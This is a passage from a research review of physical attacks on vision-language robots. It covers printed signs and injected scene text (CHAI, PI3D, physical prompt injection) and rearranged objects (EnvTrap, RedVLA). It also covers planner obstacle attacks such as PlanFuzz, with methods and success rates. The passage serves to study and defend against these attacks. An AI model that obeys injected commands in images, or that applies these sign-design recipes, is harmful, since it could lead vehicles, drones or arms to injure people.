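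*SCAM* (2025) tested models' weakness to misleading text using real photographs. Nine people photographed objects with handwritten words in the scene, and the dataset includes two other versions of each photo, one without the word and one with a word added digitally. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, the words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models, with drops for individual models ranging from under 3 points to more than 66.

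*SceneTAP* (2024) automated the choice of text and position. A language model plans a misleading text for a given image and a place where it would look natural, and a diffusion model draws it in. Printed versions also misled VLMs in real scenes. By then the targets had shifted from CLIP, which only matches images with phrases, to VLMs that write answers and can also follow instructions, including those they read in a picture. *QuISE* (2026) divides the research along the same line, separating attacks that use image text as false evidence from those that use it to redirect the model or get around its safety training.

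### How CHAI designs a sign

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used text on signs to change what a robot does. It attacked three systems in which a VLM makes the decisions. The first is a drone that has to choose a rooftop for an emergency landing, and the sign falsely labels the dangerous roof as safe. The second is DriveLM, a driving system that answers a chain of questions about six camera images before it chooses an action. Here the sign is a command, such as one to keep going while people are crossing. The third is CloudTrack, which a drone uses to find a car from a description, and the sign is a false label on the wrong car.

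The attack is black-box, but the attacker knows a good deal. They can query the same VLM offline, and they know the task and the prompt that the robot's designers gave the model. They do not know exactly where the robot will be when it sees the sign, so Burbano and colleagues look for one sign that works across many images:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\!\left[f\big(p,\, g(I_i, \pi)\big) = y_i\right].$$

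Here $\pi$ is the sign's wording and appearance, $g$ pastes the sign into image $I_i$, $p$ is the robot's prompt, $f$ is the VLM and $y_i$ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The total over 20 images can take 21 values, so the search can detect partial improvements that a pass-or-fail result on a single image would miss.

Wording is awkward to search because words have no natural order. A search can make a lamp slightly brighter and see whether the robot does slightly worse, but there is no such thing as a slightly larger "stop". Burbano and colleagues therefore use a language model, GPT-4, as a guide:

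1. Describe the robot, its prompt and the attacker's goal to the language model, and ask for a short phrase.
2. Paste the phrase into the training images in plain, high-contrast colours, and record how often the target VLM gives the answer the attacker wants.
3. Add the phrase and its score to the language model's prompt, and ask for a different one.
4. Repeat until there is a dictionary of ten phrases.

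The language model is a rough guide to which phrases a VLM might act on, and the list of past failures steers it away from phrases like those that did not work. The second stage uses the cross-entropy method to choose a phrase from the dictionary and colours for the letters and background. Each colour is three numbers from 0 to 255, so ten phrases and two colours make about 2.8 million billion possible signs. The formulation also includes font, size and position, but the experiments searched only wording and colour to save queries. Colour can determine whether an attack works. In one example, the driving system correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign, but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours.

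### CHAI's results

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a small open model, InternVL2.5 8B, on the images used in the search and on new ones. The table shows the share of images for which each model gave the attacker's answer. The no-sign rates are for the new images.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, search images | GPT-4o, new images | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, search images | InternVL, new images |
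|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 72.75% | 71.38% | 21.88% | 66.43% | 52.22% |
| Driving | 2.08% | 81.78% | 81.92% | 33.08% | 54.74% | 51.25% |
| Tracking | 0% | 92.00% | 91.00% | 15.00% | 92.50% | 66.50% |

GPT-4o almost never gave the attacker's answer without a sign, so the text caused nearly all of its failures. InternVL gave that answer for a third of the new driving images even without a sign, and adding one raised the rate by only 18 percentage points. The signs also transferred better on GPT-4o, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better ability to read text.

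These estimates are rough because the study used little more than 100 images. With a simulated rain filter, attack success rates against InternVL on new images rose from 52.22% to 62.50% for landing and from 66.50% to 76.50% for tracking. Rain is unlikely to make a sign more effective, so differences of ten points may be due to chance.

SceneTAP, which the researchers adapted as a baseline, reached 77.00% against GPT-4o in tracking but only 6.25% in landing. SceneTAP was built to change a model's answer about a picture, and naming a car is closer to that task than choosing a roof is.

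Burbano and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which mattered most. For landing with GPT-4o, the full search succeeded 72.75% of the time. Success fell to 25.50% without the colour search (dictionary wording in plain colours) and to 6.30% without the wording search (weaker wording in optimised colours). The three versions ranked in the same order in all six combinations of task and model, although removing the colour search lowered success against InternVL by only 5 to 8 points.

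The comparison probably exaggerates the importance of wording. For landing and tracking, the weaker wording came from cases where SceneTAP had not found the best phrase. In tracking with GPT-4o, the weaker wording scored 0%, even though SceneTAP reached 77.00%. A typical SceneTAP phrase would have been a fairer substitute.

In a separate test, a new sign was fitted to each landing image. These signs succeeded on 84.35% of the images they were made for, compared with 72.75% for the shared sign. On new images, their success rate fell to 48.44%, while the shared sign's was 71.38%. The individual signs transferred poorly because a sign can succeed on a single image by chance. For example, a sign that works in 50% of views has a 50% chance of succeeding on one image. Over ten images, it has only about a 1% chance of succeeding at least nine times, the number expected from a sign that works in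 90% of views.

Burbano and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial patches on the landing task, using another model, LLaVA-1.6. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. Gradients were decisive for the textures in the previous section, but white-box optimisation of the text's colour and position on InternVL brought essentially no gain over the black-box search.

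The researchers then printed their signs and put them in front of a small robotic car whose way was blocked by a second car, so the correct command from the VLM was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4.28% of photographs without a sign, 87.76% with a sign on the car in front, and 92.50% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.40% without a sign to 54.29% with one on the car and 42.14% with one beside the route. The test shows that printed text can still mislead a VLM when photographed by a real camera in poor light. It scored commands on individual camera frames, so it doesn't show how often a moving car would have crashed. The photographs without an attack also left out the objects carrying the signs, so the test had no comparison with a blank or harmless sign.

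GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it used the sign as evidence even when the sign was worded as a command. In one case, it listed the vehicle ahead, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and then concluded from the sign that moving forward was safe.

In the only closed-loop test, a drone in the AirSim simulator had to choose between landing on a clear roof and landing on one covered in debris. It landed on the clear roof in every run without a misleading sign, but on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs with one. This is a mild form of closed loop, because the researchers replayed the same flight path each time and the attack had to change only one decision. The test doesn't show whether a robot that makes dozens of decisions along a route would recover after passing the sign.

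### Keeping the text readable as the camera moves

A sign works only while the robot can read it. CHAI deals with this by averaging over views, but the attacker can also choose where to put the text. Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, present PI3D, which searches over the position and orientation of a whiteboard, poster or similar object in a 3D scene. The wording stays fixed, and the score for a placement $\Theta$ is

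$$J(\Theta) = Y(\Theta) - 0.3\,V(\Theta).$$

$Y$ is 1 if the VLM follows the text and 0 if it doesn't. $V$ ranges from 0 for a natural-looking placement to 1 for an impossible one, such as a floating board. A successful placement therefore scores at least 0.7 and a failed one at most 0, so plausibility only affects the ranking of placements with the same result.

Here too a model guides the search. A VLM proposes four placements, and a VLM "critic" judges them. Because each judgement is slow, PI3D remembers earlier placements and estimates the score of similar ones. Similarity to a remembered placement at distance $d$ metres and an angle of $r$ degrees is

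$$S = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{0.3^2} - \frac{r^2}{30^2}\right).$$

PI3D queries the critic only if a candidate's total similarity to the placements in memory is below 0.2. With one remembered placement, a board moved by 0.3 metres has a similarity of 0.37, so PI3D reuses the old result. If the board is also turned by 30 degrees, the similarity drops to 0.14 and PI3D queries the critic again. This memory works much like the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation. It cut the average time per candidate by about 30%, to 25 seconds.

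Li and Chen tested placements in three virtual environments along robot-like routes, with 50 stopping points and eight camera directions at each. The target VLM was asked only to describe the scene. Depending on the pair of models, it followed the text in 61.5% to 66.5% of cases with guided placements, compared with 32.5% to 51.8% with a single placement that the guiding model proposed without feedback. Replies that only mentioned the text did not count as following it. Twelve people rated the guided placements at 4.63 out of 7 for realism, compared with 3.70 for the single ones.

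It is less clear how well a single fixed object works as the camera moves. A camera with a 90-degree field of view would see a given poster in about two of the eight directions, so success rates above 60% cannot come from one poster tested across all eight. Those rates must either exclude views in which the poster was not visible or include more than one placement.

A person followed the model's written directions to place the object in real rooms and outdoors. The attack succeeded in 52.3% of images with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 55.8% with GPT-4o mini. The 216 images included copies digitally altered with effects such as blur and darkness, so there were probably about 36 original photographs.

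*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with much less information. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in the data that a language model processes. The attacker cannot query the robot and does not know what its user will ask, so the attacker prepares everything offline. A language model writes 100 candidate texts, and the attacker pastes each into pictures of the environment at random sizes and angles. An open VLM then tries to read them. The attacker keeps the most legible text and uses CLIP to estimate which parts of the scene attract the most attention from a vision model. Placing the text in a high-attention area raised the attack's success rate from 70% to 87% in one physical test.

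In tests with a camera-equipped ground vehicle, the attack's overall success rate ranged from 80% to 98% across six models. Ling and colleagues count any reply containing the attacker's target word as a success, which would include a reply that only quoted the sign. The rate fell from 81% to 99% at 1 metre to between 5% and 36% at 5 metres. At 60 degrees from straight ahead it was 3% to 31%, although the paper describes the attack as highly robust to viewpoint.

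Distance is less of a problem for the attacker when the robot is navigating, because a sign on its route gets larger as it approaches. A crooked sign may not mislead the robot, however. In a simulated city, rotating the text by 45 degrees cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 92% to 43%, although volunteers still found the text perfectly readable.

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied simulated household robots that share one language-model planner. Misleading text in one robot's observations could change its teammates' actions, even if they never saw the text, because the planner handled all the observations in a single prompt. The researchers inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, and describe their success rates as an upper bound.

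An attack may succeed without making the robot choose a wrong action. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies scene text that makes a robot's model reason for so long that its decision comes late.

### Noticing a note and obeying it

When a misleading sign fails, the model may have missed it or read it without acting on it. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. Their study concerns robot arms, but no arm moved during the tests. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note, then asked a VLM which item to pick up and where to put it. The 5,670 trials covered three models, three table layouts, three versions of the operator's command and 21 notes, with ten repeats of each combination. One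 of the notes was a friendly greeting, used as a control.

The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never produced the attacker's outcome, which rules out the mere presence of writing as the cause. These figures are less precise than 5,670 trials would suggest. The researchers used the models' least random setting, so the ten repeats of each trial were mostly redundant, and each model was tested on only 180 combinations of attack note, layout and command.

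Samarakoon and colleagues then searched each model's explanation for any mention of the note. Almost every successful attack (99.9%) included one, so the success rate splits into two factors:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mentions note}) \times P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{mentions note}).$$

| Model | Mentions the note | Obeys when it mentions it | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
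| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini succeeded at similar rates, but Gemini's output mentioned the note more often and also went against it more often. If Qwen's output had mentioned notes as often as Gemini's, and Qwen had still followed them at its own rate, attacks on it would have succeeded about 11% of the time. Attacks on Qwen therefore succeeded less often than attacks on Gemini mostly because Qwen was less likely to follow a note it had mentioned.

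The explanations are an imperfect guide to whether a model detected a note, though. The required answer format put the item and basket first and the explanation last, so the explanation may be a justification written after the choice. An explanation could also omit a note that the model processed but did not act on.

Success depended more on the kind of note than on the layout of the table. Notes written to look like messages from a system, operator or safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Notes that directly contradicted the operator succeeded in 20% to 47%. Notes that looked like ordinary labels for a basket or drop-off point never worked on any model.

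The last result seems to conflict with CHAI, in which false labels were very effective. A likely explanation is that the operator's command already determined which basket to choose, either by naming it or by giving a rule. In CHAI, the drone had to judge for itself which roof was safe, and the tracker had to decide which car belonged to the police. A label is probably most dangerous when the robot's task depends on the fact that the label misstates. Navigation instructions often leave the robot to work out such facts, such as which door leads to the exit.

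The attacks succeeded most often against all three models when the command gave the full sorting rule, so more detailed commands did not protect them. For Gemini, the success rate was 41.2%, compared with 21.3% when the command only named a basket. Notes that proposed a different sorting rule worked only when the command contained a rule to replace.

### Whether stronger models resist better

A stronger model reads better, which helps the attacker, but it might also be better at judging whether to follow a sign. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve VLMs on more than 200 photographs taken through smart glasses. They didn't use a robot, but some of the questions were ones a robot would face, such as which way the exit is and whether there are stairs ahead. A language model wrote several short texts for each kind of scene, and the researchers kept those that worked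 best across a range of likely questions. The table gives physical attack success rates for ten of the models on three tasks.

| Model | Refuses to describe the scene | Gives the wrong exit direction | Says a hazard is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.3% | 0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.7% | 0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 26.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 0% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23.0% | 88.4% |
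| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.7% | 76.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 42.3% | 96.1% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the Claude, GPT and two Qwen families, the larger model was more vulnerable than the smaller one in ten of twelve comparisons across the three tasks. The percentages are consistent with sets of 26 images, so small differences mean little, but many of these gaps are large. Newer generations were not consistently more or less vulnerable. Gemini 3 Flash resisted two of the attacks far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash but did worse on the third. Size does not explain all the variation either, because the Claude models were less vulnerable than most others, as the researchers also found in their tests on digital images.

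A model's ability to read text in images probably explains part of the pattern. When Li, Wang and colleagues moved the text from 1 metre to 2.5 metres away, the success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 66.7% to 28.6%. Ling and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted their attack, which succeeded 16% to 35% of the time in simulation, because it was worse at reading such text. This resistance would disappear once the model got better at reading.

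Results also depend as much on the test set-up as on the model, so a ranking of models is meaningful only within one study. GPT-4o followed a sign in 92.50% of CHAI's roadside photographs and 27.0% of the arm-planning trials, and it never gave the wrong exit direction in the smart-glasses test.

Chang and colleagues tested misleading and helpful signs on seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Signs often influenced the models' plans less than 10% of the time, even though the models could read them. Models with stronger spatial perception responded more to signs, but they followed misleading signs more readily than helpful ones.

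GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are among the newest models these studies attacked, and most of the other models date from 2024 or 2025. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra. A test of it should include useful signs as well as false ones, because a robot that ignored all writing would have an attack success rate of zero but would drive into a corridor marked as closed.

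## Changing which objects are present and where they stand

An attacker who can put up a sign can usually move furniture too. Rearranging objects requires no printer and doesn't depend on the robot's ability to read. But harmful arrangements are harder to search for than harmful camera heights, because most arrangements a computer might propose could not physically exist or would make the task impossible.

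### Why most random layouts are useless

A layout is a variable-length list of objects, each with a type, a position and an angle. The objects also stand in relations to one another, such as a cup on a shelf or a car in a lane, and moving one object can break several relations at once. Changing a layout can therefore make a scene unusable, whereas every camera height in the allowed range gives a usable scene.

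Suppose a program places objects in a room at random, and each pair has a 5% chance of overlapping. Five objects make 10 pairs, so if the pairs are independent, the chance that nothing overlaps is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With ten objects it is 10%, and with twenty it is about 1 in 17,000. A layout without overlaps must also be stable enough that nothing topples before the robot arrives, and it must leave the robot a way to do its task.

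Many generators therefore apply the rules while sampling. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) looks for obstacle layouts that bring a drone close to a collision. Its generator produces only non-overlapping obstacles inside a set zone, and a surrogate model then picks the most promising layouts. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) puts a second obstacle near the first but leaves a gap so the planner can still find a route.

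A more direct check is to solve the task again. *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?* (2026), which generates training data for robot arms, plans a path in an empty scene, places an obstacle close to it and plans again from the same start to the same goal. If the second plan succeeds, the obstacle is in the way but the task is still possible. *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026), an attack on robot-arm planners, uses a weaker rule that only keeps obstacles away from the start and the goal, so obstacles in between could in principle still block every path.

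### Building the rules into a model of the scene

*Semantically Adversarial Driving Scenario Generation with Explicit Knowledge Integration* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2021) searches for traffic scenes that confuse a car's lidar perception. It describes each scene as a tree whose root covers the whole area. The tree splits any region with several objects into four smaller regions. For a region with one object, it stores that object's type and properties, and for an empty region it stores a placeholder. This lets the same model handle scenes with any number of vehicles.

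A neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress such trees into a short list of numbers, $z$, and to rebuild them. The attacker searches over $z$, and the network turns each candidate into a scene. Rules then apply to single objects or to relations between a parent $A$ in the tree and its children $B_j$:

$$f_1(A) \rightarrow \forall j\; f_2(B_j).$$

Under this rule, if $A$ has one property, all its children must have another. For example, if $A$ is a lane, every vehicle in it must face along the lane. The search alternates between two steps. The first changes $z$ to make the perception model perform worse. The second fixes any violations of the rules in the tree and moves $z$ towards the corrected scene.

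The rules can help the search as well as keep scenes sensible. In a toy test, the program started with a random arrangement of coloured boxes and plates and had to rearrange them to match a target picture. The final error was 135.1 without rules and 14.5 with three rules, while seven other methods ended between 86.0 and 123.7. However, Ding and colleagues wrote the rules to describe the target picture, so the rules already contained part of the answer.

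The driving tests used four models that label each lidar point by object type. An attack that moved vehicles freely sometimes hurt the models' performance more than the rule-based attack did, but it produced overlapping vehicles and broke traffic rules. So an attack without rules may succeed partly by creating scenes that could never occur.

Scenes found using one model also made other models less accurate. Accuracy here is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the points a model labels as vehicles and the true vehicle points, where 1 is perfect. On models not used in the search, IoU was 0.51 to 0.92 with rearranged vehicles and 0.90 to 0.96 with small shifts to individual lidar points. Rearranging vehicles lowered IoU to 0.51–0.61 on PointNet++ but only to 0.89–0.92 on Cylinder3D. One of the rules packed vehicles close together, which may make a scene harder for any model, and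 the comparison did not include random scenes that obeyed the same rules. The tests also used fixed scenes, so they don't show how a car would have driven.

### How EnvTrap sets a trap

*EnvTrap*, by Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), targets what a robot does after recognising an object. The attacker rearranges objects already in the scene without changing the instruction, the model or the sensors. In one example, a robot told to clear a desk removes an object that would normally be safe to take away, but the attacker has arranged it to hold up something heavy, which then falls.

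The method has three stages:

1. **Link the instruction to a spatial relation.** A hand-written graph connects verbs such as "pick" and "open" to relations that can make them dangerous, such as one object supporting another. For each instruction, it gives the target object, the relation to exploit and the object that will create the hazard.
2. **Sample three matched scenes.** A physics simulator draws random placements until it has a safe scene, a trap scene and a harmless but odd scene. In the odd scene, the heavy object stands beside the support at the same distance instead of on top of it. No object may move by more than half a metre, and the robot must be able to see its target at the start.
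3. **Check the scenes.** First, the trap must stay stable for 30 seconds with no robot action. Second, the expected action must cause harm in the trap scene but complete the task harmlessly in the other two. Third, five volunteers must all judge the layouts plausible.

This produced 143 scene templates in seven categories. The table gives the results in simulation. The first five models are action policies, and the last two are world models, which also predict what will happen next.

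| Model | Completes the task in the safe scene | Causes harm in the trap scene | Causes harm in the odd scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4% |
| $\pi_0$ | 95.7% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| RT-2 | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.7% |
| ACT | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.7% |
| RDT | 88.6% | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | 85.7% | 81.4% | 0.7% |
| DreamZero | 80.0% | 86.4% | 0.0% |

Safe-scene success ranged from 80.0% to 95.7%, and trap-trigger rates from 78.6% to 92.9%. In the odd scenes, the robots caused harm at most 1.4% of the time. The world models did no better than the others, although the traps test prediction.

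Liu, Lei and colleagues also ran three of the models on physical robots, with 420 runs for each kind of scene. The robots caused harm in 82.4% of trap scenes and 1.2% of odd scenes. They completed only 59.0% of tasks in safe scenes, so a robot could set off a trap without being good at its task.

### What the harmless scenes prove

The odd scenes rule out the explanation that unfamiliar arrangements alone cause the failures. If unfamiliarity were enough, robots should also have caused harm when the heavy object stood beside the support.

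However, the large gap between trap and odd scenes is partly built into the test, because the second check guarantees that the usual action is harmful in trap scenes and harmless in odd ones. A robot that ignored the layout and always performed the usual action would cause harm in 100% of trap scenes and 0% of odd scenes, and the tested robots came close to this. Across the seven models, 83% to 90% of actions were the same in the safe and trap scenes. The robots carried on with an action they should have changed, rather than being tricked into a new one.

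The robots may have carried on because they failed to see that one object supported another, or because they represented the relation correctly but did not predict the fall. Liu, Lei and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of the action policies cannot distinguish between these causes.

Also, only three of the seven categories clearly depend on layout: objects that support others, doors that swing into something, and obstacles in the robot's path. Two others depend on the robot moving too fast or gripping too shallowly. In the remaining two, the example instructions are to put plastic in a heated pan and in a running microwave, which is dangerous wherever the other objects are. On the three layout categories alone, the models' average trap-trigger rates are 77% to 93%, so the main result doesn't depend on the other four.

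In the path-blocking category, a robot arm reaches for a target and hits an object in between. The models did this in 75% to 95% of simulated runs, and three of them did it in 90% to 95% of physical runs, with 20 runs each. These rates are weak evidence of how often a mobile robot would hit an obstacle in a corridor, because many mobile robots have a separate planner that steers around anything on the map, which the tested arm policies lack.

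### RedVLA and the value of repeated tries

While *EnvTrap* only rearranges existing objects, *RedVLA*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), adds a hazardous or fragile object, such as a knife or a wine bottle, to simulated tasks for robot arms. An object placed at random often has no effect because the arm never goes near it, so the method first records the arm's normal movements and marks where it travels, closes its gripper and repeatedly moves up and down. A person then places the object in one of these regions and adjusts it until a test model causes the intended harm.

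The search then adapts the placement to the model under attack. After each run, it finds the point $\mathbf{x}^*$ where the gripper came closest to the object or, if the aim is a wrong grasp, where it closed nearest to the object. It moves the object from its position $\mathbf{p}_k$ a short distance towards that point:

$$\mathbf{p}_{k+1} = \mathbf{p}_k + \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{x}^* - \mathbf{p}_k}{\lVert \mathbf{x}^* - \mathbf{p}_k\rVert}.$$

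The step $\alpha$ is 1 centimetre, so ten rounds can move the object at most 10 centimetres. If the new position would make objects intersect or the scene collapse, the search halves the step and tries again. The search is black-box because it needs only the arm's path.

Zhang and colleagues report that this caused the intended harm in 64.9% to 95.5% of cases, depending on the model. The table compares those rates with how often a placement worked in a single run, before and after the search refined it for that model.

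| Model | Initial placement, one run | Refined placement, one run | Reported rate, up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 38.7% | 45.9% | 64.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 46.9% | 70.5% | 90.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 42.2% | 64.3% | 89.9% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 43.3% | 69.5% | 91.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 56.7% | 57.8% | 93.2% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 57.0% | 59.3% | 95.5% |

The reported rates are much higher than the single-run rates, probably because the search, like the lighting attack on household robots, makes several attempts and stops at the first that works. Refinement raised the single-run rate by only one or two percentage points for $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, but by more than 20 points for three of the other models, so the search helps against some targets.

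The initial placements were already effective. The objects clearly caused the harm, since $\pi_0$ broke a safety rule in only 0.5% of ordinary scenes. In 36% to 64% of all runs, the robot caused harm while completing its task, so the harm did not come mainly from robots that had stopped functioning.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the size of this effect depends on how they average the results. They weight ten groups of scenarios equally, although the groups range from 3 to 35 scenarios. Weighting all 135 scenarios equally would raise OpenVLA's rate from 64.9% to about 87% and leave $\pi_{0.5}$'s at about 96%, cutting the gap from 31 percentage points to 10. OpenVLA's low score comes largely from 14 scenarios in which the robot must do two things in order, such as switching on a stove and then putting a book on it. A weak model may avoid this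 hazard only because it never reaches the second step.

In physical tests, the researchers placed a knife on the object a robot arm was supposed to pick up, or cups along the arm's path. Harm occurred in more than 80% of runs, with ten runs per task.

### Obstacles in front of moving robots

There is less evidence on moving robots, and much of it concerns planners that receive a list or map of obstacles, rather than models that interpret camera images. *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners* (2020) studied planners that start with a rough path and improve it step by step. A single obstacle in the wrong place can leave such a planner with no clear way to improve the path, and Bayesian optimisation can find these places.

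In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the position where an obstacle would delay a robot most. Their program tries an obstacle at every step of the planned route, computes the new route each time and keeps the position that gives the longest route. The obstacle has to be small enough not to block the robot completely. In a simulated warehouse with 23 destinations, the attack increased travel time by 36% on average. It delayed a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot by about 10 seconds in a tunnel but almost not at all at a simple turn.

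The obstacle existed only in the robot's map, where malicious software had inserted it. Like Raven's false position reports, this attack is semantic only in its outcome. A real box in the same place would also delay the robot, but the detour would then be correct behaviour.

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ordinary objects beside the road, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles, could make a self-driving car stop without good reason. The study's tool, PlanFuzz, uses "planning invariants", which are rules, based on normal driving, about where the added objects may be. The rules exclude putting a box directly in front of the car, for example. If the objects obey the rules, a sensible driver would carry on, so a planner that does not has made a mistake.

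One flaw was in the planner of Apollo, an open-source driving system. The planner adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres to each obstacle and treats a lane as blocked if the remaining width is less than the car's own width of 2.11 metres. If a lane is 2.8 metres wide and a box stands just outside each edge, the two margins leave only 2.0 metres. The planner therefore treats the lane as blocked, although the car would fit with 0.69 metres to spare.

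PlanFuzz changes the objects over many rounds and favours those that bring the planner's decision closer to breaking an invariant. Measuring this requires access to the planner's code, but someone exploiting a known flaw would need only the boxes. Wan and colleagues found nine flaws in three planners from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. The researchers confirmed the effects of some flaws using simulation and sensor recordings from real vehicles, but did not place boxes in front of a moving car.

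*Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (2026) comes closest to a layout attack on robots that navigate buildings by camera. A model uses a plan of the robot's last route to move one object at a time, making the next search harder while keeping the home realistic. The method is meant to create better training scenes, but an attacker could use the same loop. None of these studies rearranged real furniture in front of a camera-guided robot and measured how often it failed.

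### Whether a dangerous layout is an attack or just a hard task

A fair objection is that many of these robots followed their instructions. Nobody told the arm to protect the object on top, and the demonstrations a model was trained to copy may never have included a falling object. On this view, the tests show that some tasks are dangerous because the robots lack the necessary skill, which has little to do with deception.

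Liu, Lei and colleagues reply that people recognise the danger. Ten volunteers saw the instructions and images of 15 trap scenes and 15 safe scenes, and judged whether the robot's action would be hazardous. They judged correctly 96.0% of the time for the traps and 95.3% for the safe scenes. This supports treating the traps as semantic attacks, since the correct behaviour is still clear to a person.

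The reply has a gap, though, because the volunteers never saw the harmless but odd scenes. A volunteer who called every unusual arrangement hazardous could have scored just as well. The researchers also asked the volunteers to look for danger, whereas the robots only had an instruction to carry out. A fairer comparison would include the odd scenes and ask people how they would carry out the instruction.

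A trap must also leave the robot a safe way to act, but the three checks in *EnvTrap* do not test for one. A smaller follow-up did, using two hazards that the language model GPT-5 had proposed without seeing *EnvTrap*'s categories: an object that falls when a drawer opens and an object in the path of a door. Three models caused harm in 101 of 120 runs, although a safe alternative existed.

*RedVLA* required a reviewer and the person who built each scene to agree that a collision-free path remained. But some of its scenarios move the target object out of the arm's reach, and in one example a book replaces the pot the robot has to put on the stove. The robot could avoid a fire by leaving the book alone, but it is hard to see how it could complete the task.

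The objection therefore applies somewhat to *RedVLA*, less to *EnvTrap* and very little to PlanFuzz, whose rules exclude any scene in which stopping would be reasonable. Even where the objection holds, an attacker can exploit the missing skill. An attacker who balances a vase on a book, for example, knows what the robot will do next and needs no access to its software to cause it.

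## How a misread scene becomes a navigation failure

A robot arm can do harm with a single wrong movement, such as pulling out the book under a vase, but a navigating robot usually fails over several steps. It misreads the scene, the mistake changes its map or plan, and the robot ends up somewhere it should not be and has to decide what to do from there. Some mistakes have no effect. For example, a robot that takes a poster for a doorway still reaches the kitchen if its route never goes near the poster.

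### What each kind of error does to a route

The table lists the main errors and the failures they tend to cause.

| What the robot gets wrong | What it does next | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| It misses a real object | Plans a path through the object, or passes its goal | Collision, or a search that runs out of time |
| It detects an object that is not there | Avoids the object, or accepts it as the goal | Detour, standing still, early stop |
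| It places an obstacle too close | Brakes or swerves | Standing still, detour, collision with something else |
| It places an obstacle too far away | Brakes too late | Collision |
| It is wrong about its own location | Follows the right route from the wrong place | Wrong turn, wrong destination |
| It is wrong about what its operator wants | Heads for another goal, or acts as if it had finished | Wrong destination, early stop, unsafe landing |

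The resulting navigation failure depends on the robot's task as well as on the error. Chen, Tu and colleagues hid a television from the detector of a robot that was looking for it, so the robot had to search for longer. If a television were in the robot's path, failing to recognize it could lead to a collision. But the robot might not hit it, because many robots avoid obstacles by measuring distance and don't need to know what the obstacle is.

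Distance errors can hide objects. In *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (2022), researchers misled networks that estimate distance from a single camera by putting a patch on the back of a vehicle. The patch covered a ninth of the vehicle's rear and caused an average distance error of more than 6 metres. It also had a 93% success rate against 3D object detection, which depends on those distances.

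The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026) describes how ordinary heat sources can make a thermal camera miss a real obstacle or detect one that isn't there.

An error about the instruction is harder to find afterwards, because the robot may see everything correctly and drive well. An engineer who inspects its map will find no false obstacle or wrong position. Signs that give commands, like CHAI's in the driving test, can cause this kind of error, while false labels, like those on CHAI's rooftops, cause an ordinary error about the scene.

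Almost any of these errors can make a robot stop, since engineers often design robots to stop in uncertain situations. Raven's false position reports caused deadlock and also herded robots to the wrong place. Stopping creates a new danger when a car does it on a fast road, whereas a delivery robot that stops in an empty corridor merely fails its task.

### Striped patterns and the distance to an obstacle

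A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, so each point in the scene appears at a slightly different horizontal position in the two images. This difference is called the disparity, and it is larger for closer objects. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the relationship, which can be written as

$$z = \frac{f\,b}{d},$$

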